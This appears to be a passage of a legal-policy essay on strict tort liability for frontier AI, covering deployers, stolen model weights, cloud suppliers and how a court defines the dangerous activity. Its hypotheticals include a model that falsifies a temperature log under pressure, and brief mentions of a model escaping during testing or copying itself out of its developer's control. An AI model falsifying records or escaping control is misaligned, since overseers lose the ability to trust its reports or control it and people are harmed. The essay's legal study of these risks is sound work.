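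He argues that the deployer should pay first because it will face many similar claims, learn what keeps going wrong, and then sue the manufacturer once for all of them. This makes sense for delivery robots that dent a few hundred cars a year. But after 120 deaths in one summer, O may go bankrupt before it can sue the manufacturer.

It is also unclear whether O's agent would count as high-risk. Bertolini finds the AI Act's test uncertain, partly because a provider can document its own reasons for deciding that a system isn't high-risk. He wants an official procedure to settle the question in advance.

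### What deployers cannot do

The Future of Life Institute takes the opposite view from the Parliament. The findings in its ARCH Act state that no deployer can absorb or insure against a catastrophe and that deployers have limited ability to test or safeguard the models they use.

The point about testing is only partly persuasive. A car owner can't inspect the design of the brakes either, and O did not need to understand M to make the log read-only. But O had no practical way to discover that M would falsify records under pressure, while D could have tested for this in thousands of simulated warehouses. This is a reason to make D liable as well, but it doesn't excuse O.

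The point about money is much stronger. If losses are again $1.2 billion, and O has $200 million in assets and $100 million of insurance, the families will recover at most a quarter of their losses. The prospect of a larger judgment would not make O any more careful.

Running agents is also becoming common. In 2020, the European Parliament described technology with this much autonomy as very rare. By 2026, Ramakrishnan wrote that models had started to work as programmers, scientific researchers, research assistants and customer-service representatives. Strict liability for a dangerous activity requires that the activity be uncommon, so it will become harder to justify in court for deployers as more firms run agents, even if training the underlying models remains rare.

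Some firms might also decide not to use agents. In a 2020 survey that the European Commission cites, 43 percent of European companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle, making it the most common external one. The survey is old and covers AI in general. It also doesn't separate fear of strict rules from fear of unclear ones. Bertolini expects a clear strict rule to encourage adoption, because firms could calculate the cost and insure against it. That may be true of ordinary accidents, but insurers would find it much harder to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

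### The ARCH Act's exemption

Section 6 of the ARCH Act exempts small modifiers such as F. It also exempts deployers that use or operate a model and firms that build one into an "agent, or workflow". O is therefore not liable under the Act, however dangerous the permissions it gave M.

The exemption does not cover a developer's own affiliates. A company such as Amazon, which both trains models and delivers parcels, could not claim the exemption if its own frontier model had been running the warehouse.

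Section 6(c) preserves deployers' liability under all other law, so the families could still sue O for negligence. They would have good evidence, since O let an agent told to save energy edit the only record of the temperature. But they can collect the whole $1.2 billion from D without proving that anyone was careless, so they have little reason to pay for a second lawsuit. In practice, O may have to pay only if D brings a claim against it, which would again depend on the state's general law.

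The exemption is sensible for a small shop that uses an agent to answer emails, but it is too generous to O. O can still be sued for negligence, but that will influence its behaviour only if it expects somebody to sue.

### California's AB 316

Under California law, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by its AI agent may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Governor Newsom approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The rule applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system.

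The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". It removes one defense but does not create a new claim. In a negligence suit, the families would still have to prove that O was careless. If O had checked the warehouse every day with a separate thermometer, and M had falsified its readings too, O could win.

The new provision also lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. O therefore can't argue that M acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent falsifying a temperature log. These arguments are similar, and courts will have to tell them apart. The foreseeability argument should become harder to make as developers publish more reports of models that falsify checks.

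A ban on blaming the AI is separate from strict liability. The European Parliament's 2020 draft included the ban in both its strict rule for high-risk systems and its fault-based rule for all others. The ARCH Act has a similar clause, but it already makes the developer liable without fault, so the clause mainly prevents arguments about causation. California's ban stops O from using M's autonomy as an excuse, but O can still prove that it was careful.

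### The logistics agent

Under existing American law, the families would sue both companies for negligence, and perhaps D for a defective product. A court would be unlikely to hold O strictly liable for using software that many other firms use.

A statute could produce three different results. Suppose again that the losses are $1.2 billion and O can pay $300 million.

| Who is strictly liable | What the families recover | Who bears the loss |
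|---|---|---|
| O only | $300 million, or $2.5 million per death | O pays until it is bankrupt; the families bear the other $900 million unless they prove a claim against D |
| D only | $1.2 billion | D, unless it or the families prove that O was negligent |
| Both | $1.2 billion | D pays first and recovers O's share, as far as O can pay |

If a court assigned 40 percent of the responsibility to O in the last of these cases, O would owe D $480 million but could pay only $300 million, so D would bear the remaining $900 million of the loss.

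The best rule for a catastrophe is to make both companies liable. D can afford to compensate the families and can train M not to falsify records, while O can restrict what M can access. But O's strict liability should be capped at an amount it can realistically insure. The cap should depend on the setting, so that a firm storing insulin needs more cover than one storing furniture, and it should not apply if O was negligent. The law should require O to buy insurance up to the cap, as the 2020 draft required of operators. An insurer would probably ask who can edit the temperature log before selling O a policy.

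The 2020 draft divides the loss by each party's control over the risk, and that method would work well here. Experts could run M again in a simulated warehouse with a read-only log, and give other models the permissions O gave M. If M kept the insulin cold when it couldn't edit the log, and the other models falsified the log as M did, O should bear most of the loss, up to its limit. If the other models left the log alone, D should bear most of the loss.

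## Stolen and leaked model weights

In the fourth hypothetical case, a thief steals M's weights and uses the model in an attack that kills 120 people. O was D's customer and F downloaded a copy that D had chosen to publish, but the thief had no permission from D. Product liability doesn't apply because D never sold the thief anything, and D would say that it was a victim too.

A state could impose strict liability for storing dangerous model weights. Whoever stored the weights would then be liable for harm done with a stolen copy, however good their security had been. American courts already apply a rule like this to explosives.

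### The explosion near Anchorage

On 7 December 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage magazine north of Anchorage, damaging buildings within two miles and some farther away. Four young men had broken in and set a charge, apparently to hide their theft of explosives from the magazine a day or two earlier. An insurance company and others sued du Pont, which leased the magazine, and Yukon Equipment, which ran it.

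The Supreme Court of Alaska's *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978) held both companies strictly liable. The magazine stood on federal land set aside for explosives, 3,820 feet from the nearest building used for anything else, and its location apparently complied with federal rules. The court nevertheless followed a 1931 federal decision that found no reason to treat dynamite differently when it explodes in storage. It thought the companies would also lose under the Second Restatement's six factors, but it refused to weigh those factors for explosives because they "suggest a negligence standard".

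The thieves' crime did not excuse the companies either. The companies knew that thieves had broken into their magazines at least six times before, so another break-in was not extraordinary. The court added that an explosion at the site was the kind of harm that made storing explosives dangerous.

D's lawyers would use that last point, because M's weights hurt nobody until someone takes a copy from D's servers and runs it. If the four men had used the stolen explosives to blow up a shop in Anchorage, the court would have faced a harder question, which its opinion doesn't answer.

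The families could reasonably reply that the main reason to call storing weights dangerous is that someone may steal them. Unlike explosives, which can go off by accident in storage, weights are harmless unless someone runs them. A court that accepted this reason could hardly then treat theft as unexpected. The families would have more difficulty persuading the court to call storage abnormally dangerous in the first place.

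Some states are also less strict than Alaska. The Supreme Court of Alaska cites decisions from Colorado and New Mexico that impose strict liability for stored explosives only when the site is unsuitable. A court that took this approach to weights would probably ask how well D had protected them, which is close to asking whether D was negligent.

### Stolen anthrax and a stolen gun

Anthrax is a closer comparison, because someone can steal it and use it against strangers. In autumn 2001, Robert Stevens, who worked at American Media in Florida, died after inhaling anthrax that someone had sent by mail. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that poor security had let someone take the anthrax from an army laboratory in Maryland or another research facility, and that samples had been missing from the army laboratory as early as 1992.

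In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida held 4–1 that a laboratory handling such materials owes the public a duty of reasonable care to keep them from thieves. The widow still had to prove that the defendants had been careless and that this had caused the death.

The court did not reject strict liability for the holder of anthrax. The widow had conceded that she couldn't bring such a claim against the federal government, and the court considered only reasonable care. The majority described strict liability as "the first cause of action that comes to mind". The case therefore doesn't support the argument D would make, that if the holder of anthrax is liable only for negligence, the holder of a computer file should be too.

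Justice Wells, who dissented, would have applied strict liability only to people whom the laboratory should have recognised as likely to be harmed, not to the general public. That limit comes from the first Restatement, and the Second Restatement dropped it. A court that kept the limit would probably reject the families' claim, since a thief could use M against any town in the country.

Ramakrishnan cites the anthrax case to argue that negligence covers stolen weights. He acknowledges that courts sometimes refuse to hold a defendant liable for a criminal's misuse. But they often allow the claim when the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was severe and highly foreseeable.

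North Carolina's supreme court was less generous to the victim in *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013). A 52-year-old man took a gun from his parents' home and shot his girlfriend. She alleged that his parents knew he was dangerous and had left their guns where he could get them. The court held that they owed her no duty to secure the guns, so she could not sue them even for negligence. It feared that otherwise gun owners could be sued almost whenever someone stole their gun and shot somebody.

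Guns at home are a poor comparison for M. Millions of people own them, and the parents were not running a business. D keeps one of a handful of such models for profit, and a single theft could lead to far more deaths. Still, the decision suggests that a court might refuse to impose any liability for possession alone. A state that wants strict liability for stored weights should therefore enact it by statute.

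### How weights differ from explosives

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft. The theft of explosives is easier to notice because the stock is missing, and Yukon Equipment knew about its break-ins. Someone who steals weights can also use the copy in repeated attacks and pass it on. Police can seize the computers they find, but they can't be sure they have found every copy.

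A stolen copy of M will also work as well in five years as it does today, but it will give criminals less of an advantage as similar models become easier to get. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for two years after the theft, another developer could train a model as capable as M with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of what D used.

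Unlike a quarry owner, who can't blast without explosives, D can often delete a dangerous model and carry on its business with other models. Suppose D keeps the weights of an old model that is worth $1 million a year to its researchers. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that someone will steal them, and a theft would cause $300 million of harm on average, so the expected harm is $3 million a year. Under strict liability, D would delete the weights or find a much safer way to store them. Under negligence, it would probably keep them where they were as long as its security was reasonable, because courts seldom ask whether a company should have kept such a thing at all.

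### How well developers protect their weights

The case for strict liability is stronger if a serious risk remains after reasonable precautions. A 2024 report by RAND, a research organisation, set out five levels of security for model weights. The possible attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a testing firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

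*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. It also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The incident shows that a developer's security also depends on the outsiders it trusts, although using a model is different from taking its weights.

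Developers have good commercial reasons to guard their weights. But in another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) doubt that these reasons are enough to make developers secure their weights against states. Companies racing to build better models may treat security as an expense that slows them down, and they invest less in it if they think their rivals are doing the same. The companies' published commitments are voluntary and follow different standards. The report also concedes that there is little precedent for a private company's AI security failure causing great harm to the public.

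A company acting alone may not be able to reach the highest levels of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that protecting the know-how behind a model at levels 4 and 5 could require isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and help from the national security community. Weights are easier to protect because a company can keep them on a few secured servers, so securing them may not require all of these measures.

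In a lawsuit, the families would argue that D was careless to stop at level 3 when it held something a foreign state would want. D would answer that its competitors did the same. If the jury found level 3 reasonable, the families would lose their negligence claim. But that finding would also mean that reasonable care had left a known risk of theft by states, which is a good argument for strict liability.

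Strict liability alone would not enable D to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Mitch and colleagues expect the most protection from mandatory government standards, backed by inspections and by government teams that try to break in. A state could require such standards and still make D pay if they failed to prevent a theft.

### The Legal Priorities Project's proposal

Writing for the Legal Priorities Project, the predecessor of the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold (2023) recommended in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that Congress consider either strict liability for developers when someone maliciously uses a stolen model or openly released weights, or a legal duty to keep weights secure. Arnold warned that without reform, courts may decide that the criminal's act breaks the chain of causation, and victims could then sue only a criminal with little money.

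The first option covers both theft and publication because, if D were strictly liable for stolen weights but not for published ones, it could avoid liability by publishing M.

Arnold also suggests a safe harbour, which would protect developers that met certain conditions, or limiting strict liability to the largest developers. The size limit is sensible because those companies hold the most dangerous weights and can best afford to guard them. A safe harbour for good security would largely defeat the purpose of strict liability if it removed all liability, because the families would recover nothing when D had followed the official standard and a thief stole the weights anyway. Protecting such a developer only from punitive damages would be better, since it would still have to compensate the families.

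Arnold separately recommends strict liability when a model copies itself out of the developer's control. This is easier to justify than liability for stolen weights, because the developer could not blame a thief.

### Theft under the ARCH Act

The ARCH Act doesn't mention theft. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 summary of the bill says the rule applies to those who "develop and release" the most powerful systems. D would argue that losing M to a thief is not releasing it. The families could answer that "development" includes storage, because nobody can develop a model without keeping its weights somewhere. That argument is weaker if D finished work on M months before the theft.

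Section 5(b) covers stolen models too, so the families don't need to win this point. D could still argue that its contribution was too remote because of the theft, and the families would cite the Anchorage case in reply.

The Act may also recreate the incentive that Arnold warned about. If D publishes M, it can rely on the time and foreseeability limits in section 5(d), but neither applies if a thief takes M. D might respond to a theft by publishing M. It could then claim that any later attacker had used a published copy, and the families would struggle to prove otherwise because the copies are identical. Treating stolen and published weights alike would remove this incentive.

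### Outsiders, insiders and trusted recipients

If an outsider breaks into D's servers, D is the only company whose security failed. Employers usually pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but not for a theft that an employee commits for his own ends, so if an insider stole the weights, the families would have to show that D was careless in hiring or supervising him. Stevens's widow similarly alleged that Battelle had failed to check the backgrounds of people with access to anthrax. Under strict liability for storage, the families would not have to prove carelessness. This liability should apply whether the insider sells the weights to one buyer or posts them online.

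A trusted recipient can also lose the weights. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online a week after the company announced it, as Arnold notes, while Meta was sharing it with approved researchers. If the covered activity is storage, D could argue that only the recipient was carrying it on. If the recipient was a small testing firm, it could not pay 120 families. If it was a federal laboratory such as Los Alamos, which has held the weights of OpenAI's o3, the families would probably have to prove negligence, as Stevens's widow did.

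The families might not even know who lost the weights. The widow's complaint traced the strain of anthrax to the army laboratory but left open whether someone had taken it from there or from another facility. If a tester, a government laboratory and D all held identical copies of M, and police find M on an attacker's computer, the families may be unable to tell which copy the thief took.

A statute should therefore make the developer strictly liable for every copy it keeps or gives to someone else. The developer could protect itself by inspecting a recipient's security before handing over a copy and by requiring the recipient, by contract, to pay for losses caused by the recipient's own carelessness. The ARCH Act's ban on shifting liability to other firms would need an exception for such contracts.

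### The stolen weights

In the fourth hypothetical case, a court applying the common law would probably refuse to extend the rule on explosives to M's weights, so the families would have to prove negligence. They would have a good chance if D had ignored earlier break-ins, but they would probably lose if D's security matched the best in the industry.

A statute should make D strictly liable even then. D created M, kept it for its own benefit and decided who could have a copy, while the victims could do nothing to protect the weights. The rule should cover only frontier models whose weights are not already public, so that it does not apply to a student with a downloaded copy of Kimi. It should also require D to report a suspected theft promptly, because D may be the only one who knows of it, and a warning would give water utilities and hospitals time to strengthen their defences.

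The case for holding a developer strictly liable is weakest if a foreign state steals its model despite excellent security and itself uses the model to carry out an attack. Defending companies against foreign states is partly the government's job, so a public fund should bear part of the loss.

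## Cloud providers, investors and other suppliers

D may train M on computers that belong to a cloud company, C, which may also own part of D and sell access to M on its own platform. If M disables the hospital network, the patients' families may want to sue C as well as D. They would have to show that C was carrying on the dangerous activity and not merely helping with it.

### What cloud companies do for AI developers

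*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, wrote the report, drawing partly on the companies' internal documents.

Much of a cloud company's work is like a landlord's. It rents servers to anyone who pays, and D may be training M in the same building where a bank's payroll is processed. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic's rush to secure capacity from SpaceX, Google and others.

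Cloud companies sometimes build a cluster for a single laboratory. In 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built with OpenAI for OpenAI's exclusive use. Amazon and Anthropic worked together on Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million chips that Anthropic uses to train and run its Claude models. Amazon reports that the two companies' engineers talk almost every day, about everything from low-level optimisation to the design of future chips.

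Cloud companies also host a range of models for their own customers, through services such as Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure AI Model Catalog and Google's Vertex AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that sales through cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The cloud company keeps a fee on each sale.

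Finally, cloud companies invest in developers. After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of it and Google 13.4 percent. After OpenAI reorganised in 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of it. Some of these deals give the cloud company influence over the developer. The FTC found at least one partnership in which the cloud company's executives could advise the developer, and at least one that gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. One agreement in effect stopped the developer from releasing a new model itself before the model was available on its partner's cloud.

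### Control or participation

The Seventh Circuit's PCB case is a useful guide to C's position because Monsanto did more than sell Westinghouse the chemicals. Its 1970 sales agreement required Westinghouse to use its best efforts to keep PCBs out of the environment. Monsanto also told Westinghouse how to dispose of the waste and how to treat water before releasing it into the sewers. The city of Bloomington argued that these steps made Monsanto a participant in the disposal.

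The majority held that Westinghouse alone had carried on the activity, because Monsanto did not control the PCBs after selling them. It also thought it wrong to penalise a seller for trying to make its product less harmful.

Judge Cudahy dissented. He would have asked whether Monsanto took part in the disposal, even if Westinghouse had the final say. He pointed out that a manufacturer almost never controls its product after a sale, so under a test based on control it escapes liability whatever else it does. He agreed that selling a product is not usually participation and doubted the city would win, but he would have let the city try.

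C would not be strictly liable under either test if it only rented out servers. If C sent twenty engineers to help train M, it would not be liable under the majority's test as long as D made the decisions, but it might be liable under Cudahy's.

The families have one argument that Bloomington lacked, which is that the supplier still had control. Monsanto's chemicals had left its premises, but M runs on C's machines, and C could switch them off. C would answer that being able to stop an activity isn't the same as carrying it out, just as a landlord who can evict a quarry company isn't the one doing the blasting. That is a good answer if C doesn't know what D is running, but a weaker one if C helped plan the work.

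Under another doctrine, anyone who knowingly helps someone commit a tort is also liable for it. Cudahy noted that the Restatement's drafters declined to decide whether this doctrine covers torts that require no fault. The doctrine would be awkward to apply here, because if D trains M carefully, D has done nothing wrong that C could know about.

The rule that makes a quarry owner liable for a hired firm's blasting rarely helps the families either, because D is the customer and C the supplier. The rule could apply if C paid D to build a model for it. One cloud company in the FTC's study saw its partnership as an alternative to developing models itself, and PPC Land reports that Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. But an investor with a licence gets whatever the developer decides to make, rather than ordering a particular job as the quarry owner does. A contract for a model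 with specified hacking abilities would be much closer to hiring a blaster.

The common law claim against C is strongest when C hosts M for its own customers. C then runs M, earns a fee and can cut customers off, as D does with its own API. A court that held D strictly liable for hosting M would find it hard to treat C differently.

Shareholders face much less liability risk, because they usually lose no more than their investment. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that under a federal pollution statute, a parent company did not become the operator of its subsidiary's factory by owning and supervising the subsidiary, but could become one by managing the factory's waste itself.

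### Suppliers and investors under the ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act exempts companies that supply computing, hosting and storage, unless they "direct or materially shape" the model's design, training, fine-tuning, evaluation or release. It exempts suppliers of datasets, testing tools and software on similar terms. A firm that sold D a standard collection of scientific articles would clearly be exempt, but one that designed training exercises to make M better at hacking might not be.

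The Act's definition of a frontier developer determines which investors are liable. It includes anyone who controls a developer, or shares common control with one, through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. It excludes passive investors and lenders who have no such authority.

The size of a stake therefore makes no difference. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust generally elects most of the directors, and a company the founders organised has 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters put to stockholders. Lichtenberg notes that Amazon could eventually convert loans into shares and own 23.6 percent, but it would still be a passive investor under the Act unless it began managing Anthropic's work on models.

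Read literally, the definition also covers individuals. D's chief executive controls D through this kind of authority, so the families could argue that she personally owes them $1.2 billion. The Act excludes individual board members who lack managerial authority, which suggests that individuals who have it are covered, though the drafters were probably thinking of parent companies. A legislature should say whether it means to cover individuals.

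The "materially shape" test has much less effect than it appears to, because section 6(a) already exempts everyone outside the chain of development. Suppose C were a specialist cloud company that had never trained a large model itself, and it redesigned M's training for D. C would lose the exemption for infrastructure but would still not be liable under the Act, because section 6(a) would exempt it. The test could matter for a company such as Google, which trains its own frontier models.

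If legislators want the test to work, they should make suppliers that fail it liable. They should also narrow it, because a chip designer whose faster chips let D train a more capable model does not decide what the model learns. A better test would be whether the supplier helped decide what M would learn, how D would test it, or when D would release it. A cloud company would fail this test if it pressed D to launch M before the safety tests were finished.

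The Act's ban on passing liability to other firms also treats suppliers unequally, because it protects only firms that are not frontier developers. D could make Google, which is a frontier developer, cover its losses, but not a specialist cloud company.

### How nuclear law protects suppliers

A nuclear plant also depends on many suppliers, including the reactor's designer and the firms that make its pumps and fuel. Two international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make the plant's operator strictly liable for an accident. In general, victims can claim only from the operator or its insurer, even if a supplier's faulty pump caused the accident. The operator can recover what it paid only from a supplier whose written contract allows it or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose. The operator must carry insurance, and the treaties let countries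 cap what it owes.

The American Price-Anderson Act achieves a similar result differently. It lets victims sue suppliers, but the insurance and industry fund behind each large plant cover anyone who may be liable for an accident there. A victim who wins against the reactor's designer therefore collects from the same money as one who wins against the operator. Lawyers call this economic channelling, to distinguish it from the legal channelling in the treaties.

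Suppliers wanted this protection because an accident could have cost them far more than they stood to earn. In 1957, private insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant, while a government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Reactor makers told Congress that they would not continue without limits on their liability. Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability.

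The ARCH Act provides only part of this arrangement. It channels its own strict liability to frontier developers, but victims can still sue C for negligence, and no insurance fund backs either company. A threat to withdraw, like the one nuclear suppliers made, would also be less believable from cloud companies, which have already invested enormous sums in AI without special protection. But they have never faced strict liability for AI and might invest less if they did.

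### Whether suppliers should pay

The most obvious reason to include suppliers is that they have money. A disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars might bankrupt even a leading developer. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, but much of that value could disappear after a catastrophe, while Amazon would still have its retail business and its other cloud customers.

Fairness also supports extending liability to the big investors. Lichtenberg calculates that Amazon and Google had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion on Anthropic by the time it went public. If those who profit from a dangerous activity should pay for the damage it causes, these two companies are obvious candidates.

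But not all suppliers are rich. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a six-year contract with Volta, which had only just launched. If the law made every cloud supplier strictly liable, developers might prefer to rent from small companies with few assets, which could charge less because they could go bankrupt after a disaster instead of paying for all the harm.

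A cloud company such as C can also check who is renting an unusually large cluster and shut the cluster down. This could stop a stranger from secretly training a dangerous model, but it adds less when the customer is D, which knows far more about M than C does. C may also have promised not to look at its customers' data. A legal duty to verify large customers and act on warnings would achieve much of the benefit without making C pay for every disaster.

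Including suppliers would multiply the amount of insurance needed. If D, C, a chip maker, a data supplier and an investor could each owe the whole $1.2 billion, they might buy $6 billion of cover in total for a loss that victims could recover only once. Insurers would charge the suppliers less than they charge D, but would still have to set aside capital for every policy.

Sharing the loss can also weaken D's incentive to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs D $500,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a $1.2 billion disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. It prevents $1.2 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth taking.

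- **If D bears the whole loss**, the precaution saves D $1.2 million a year, and D takes it.
- **If D bears 40 percent and C bears the rest**, it saves D only $480,000, and D does not take it.

C would save $720,000 in the second case, so it could pay D to take the precaution or require it in their contract. But C would first have to know about the precaution. This is likely if C's engineers work on M every day and unlikely if C only rents out servers.

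The law should therefore keep strict liability on D and require it to buy insurance, as nuclear law does with plant operators. Suppliers and investors should be strictly liable only if they help decide how D trains, tests or releases M. A company that hosts M for its own customers should have to pay any damages that D cannot pay, which would give it a good reason to check D's insurance before adding M to its catalogue. Everyone else should remain liable for negligence.

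### The internal test and the modified model

In the first hypothetical case, suppose D was testing M on C's servers when M disabled the hospital network. C should not be strictly liable for renting out the servers, even if it had built the cluster for D alone, because D still decides what to run on them.

The answer should change if C's engineers designed the test and left the test environment connected to the internet. The families could then argue that C was negligent and also that it took part in the activity. The ARCH Act probably would not help them, because its chain of development covers designing, training, modifying and releasing a model, but not evaluating one. Even if C lost its exemption as an infrastructure provider, it could still be outside the chain.

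In the third case, suppose the criminal rented ordinary servers from C and installed F's version of M himself. The families should then have to prove that C was negligent, perhaps by showing that it had ignored warnings about him. If C instead offered F's version in its own catalogue, it both supplied the model and ran it for him. C should then be strictly liable if it knew that the refusals were gone, just as F should be for supplying the altered model. The ARCH Act would exempt C either way, unless C was an affiliate of D.

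## How the definition of the activity decides the legal test

A legislature can define the covered activity in a statute, but a court applying the common law must decide how to describe the defendant's activity before it can ask whether that activity is abnormally dangerous. D's lawyers will say that D writes software, and the victims' families will say that D gave criminals a machine for attacking water plants. Both descriptions may be accurate, but only the families' description could meet the Restatement's test.

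### A chemical spill outside Chicago

In January 1979, the chemical company American Cyanamid filled a leased railway tank car in Louisiana with 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid used to make plastics and fibres. A railway took the car to a switching yard outside Chicago, where workers saw liquid gushing from an outlet with a broken lid. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes for a few hours. State officials made the yard's owner, the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, clean up the site. The railroad then sued Cyanamid for the cleanup cost of nearly $1 million.

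In 1987, the Northern District of Illinois described the activity as transporting acrylonitrile in bulk through a residential area and held Cyanamid strictly liable. The Seventh Circuit reversed in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1990). Judge Posner wrote that "the relevant activity is transportation, not manufacturing and shipping." Under that description, the railways carried on the activity and Cyanamid was only their customer. Courts still cite the opinion for the principle that activities, not substances, can be abnormally dangerous, as a federal court in Missouri did in a 2019 case about herbicides.

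Posner also worried about how far the trial judge's reasoning would reach. In the full opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, he notes that acrylonitrile was only the 53rd most dangerous of the 125 hazardous materials that American railways carried in the greatest volume. The railroad's lawyer admitted that her argument also covered the 52 more dangerous ones. Posner saw no sign that a well-maintained rail car would leak. He attributed the leak to carelessness, which he thought negligence law could deal with.

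The railroad was partly responsible for the description of the activity that defeated its claim. Cyanamid had leased the car, loaded it and apparently agreed to maintain it, so the railroad could have argued that Cyanamid was a transporter. The railroad's lawyer treated those facts as irrelevant, and Posner held that the railroad had given up the argument, though he doubted it would have succeeded.

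The families in the water utility case could make the same mistake by arguing only that M is dangerous. They would do better to argue that D was running M during the attack and could have cut off the customer's access.

### Five descriptions of the same conduct

Suppose a developer, D, has trained a model, M, sold access to it and published its weights. The table applies the Third Restatement's two conditions to five descriptions of what D did. The last follows Weil's wording in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

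| Description | Risk that remains despite everyone's reasonable care | Uncommon? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Low, because most programs cannot physically hurt anyone | No; people do it in almost every industry | Not abnormally dangerous |
| Providing AI services | Low on average, because the category includes translation and spelling correction | No; many companies provide them and the public uses them daily | Not abnormally dangerous |
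| Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Doubtful, because a training run rarely hurts anyone unless the court also counts later escape, theft or misuse | Yes; only a handful of companies do it | Probably not abnormally dangerous |
| Publishing the weights of a model that can attack water utilities unaided | High if the court counts criminals' attacks, much lower if it assumes that users take care | Yes, for now | Could go either way |
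| Deploying systems that are unpredictable and uncontrollable | High, if the systems can cause physical harm | Yes if only developers deploy them, doubtful if their customers do too | The best chance of qualifying |

The general descriptions fail the test because they group M with thousands of harmless programs, which lowers the average danger. Blasting would fail for the same reason if a court classified it as construction, which Shavell lists among the common activities not subject to strict liability.

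The compute threshold solves the problem of common usage because so few companies pass it. But passing it is weak evidence of how dangerous a carefully conducted training run is.

The narrow descriptions are more likely to pass the legal test, but the families must then prove that D's conduct fits them. This is particularly difficult with Weil's wording, because a model that reliably attacks water utilities whenever a customer asks is neither unpredictable nor uncontrollable, although it may be D's most dangerous model. His description fits a model that escapes during testing much better than one that follows a criminal's instructions.

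Under the Second Restatement, a court would also consider whether the activity suited its place and how valuable it was to the community. Because M can reach a hospital anywhere, what D's computers are connected to matters much more than where they are. Posner's favourite example of strict liability is *Guille v. Swan*, an 1822 case about a balloonist who landed in a New York vegetable garden. A crowd ran to help him and trampled the crop. He had to pay for the damage, although nobody at the time could steer a balloon to an exact spot. Posner's explanation is that the balloonist could have flown over the empty country nearby. D could likewise have tested M on a network with no outside connection, and the availability of that alternative would strengthen the families' claim in the hospital case.

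The value factor makes the choice of description even more important. AI services as a whole are enormously valuable to the community, so D would want the court to weigh their total value. The families would ask it to weigh only the benefit of giving strangers a tool for attacking water plants. That benefit is much smaller, though not zero, because security engineers could use the same tool.

Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, argues that neither factor belongs in the test. A court has to weigh costs against benefits to decide that New York is the wrong place for ballooning, as it would in a negligence case. He sees no need for strict liability if the court can do this well, and he argues that the factors won't help if it can't. The Third Restatement dropped both factors, although location can still affect how large the risk is and whether the activity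 is common.

### Whether to count developers or users

Weil considers frontier AI uncommon because of the computing it requires. Ramakrishnan doubts that this argument will work for long, because he expects more developers, including foreign ones, to learn to build models with dangerous abilities. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that other companies would soon have models as capable as Anthropic's new hacking model, and that open Chinese models would match it within a year and a half.

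Weil and Ramakrishnan are partly counting different things. Training one of the most capable models of the day may remain rare even if the abilities of last year's models spread widely, while developing a model that can attack a water utility will probably become more common every year. The families would therefore prefer Weil's description on the question of how common the activity is, even if a description based on M's abilities would help them more with the danger condition.

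The Third Restatement's comments, which Shavell quotes, treat an activity as common if "a large fraction of the people in the community" carry it on. Even fifty companies training such models would be far too few. But the drafters also treat an activity as common if it is "pervasive within the community". One company's gas mains therefore count as common because, according to a 2005 draft, most residents "are connected to the activity". D could make the same argument about a chatbot that most of the town uses.

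Simons objects that a "connection" to an activity can mean almost anything. People who live beside a blasting site are presumably not connected to the blasting, and he asks why not. If the difference is that gas customers benefit from the gas, he thinks courts should rely on that benefit openly instead of calling the activity common. Even then, it would be hard to decide which benefits count, since blasting makes buildings cheaper for everyone and is still subject to strict liability.

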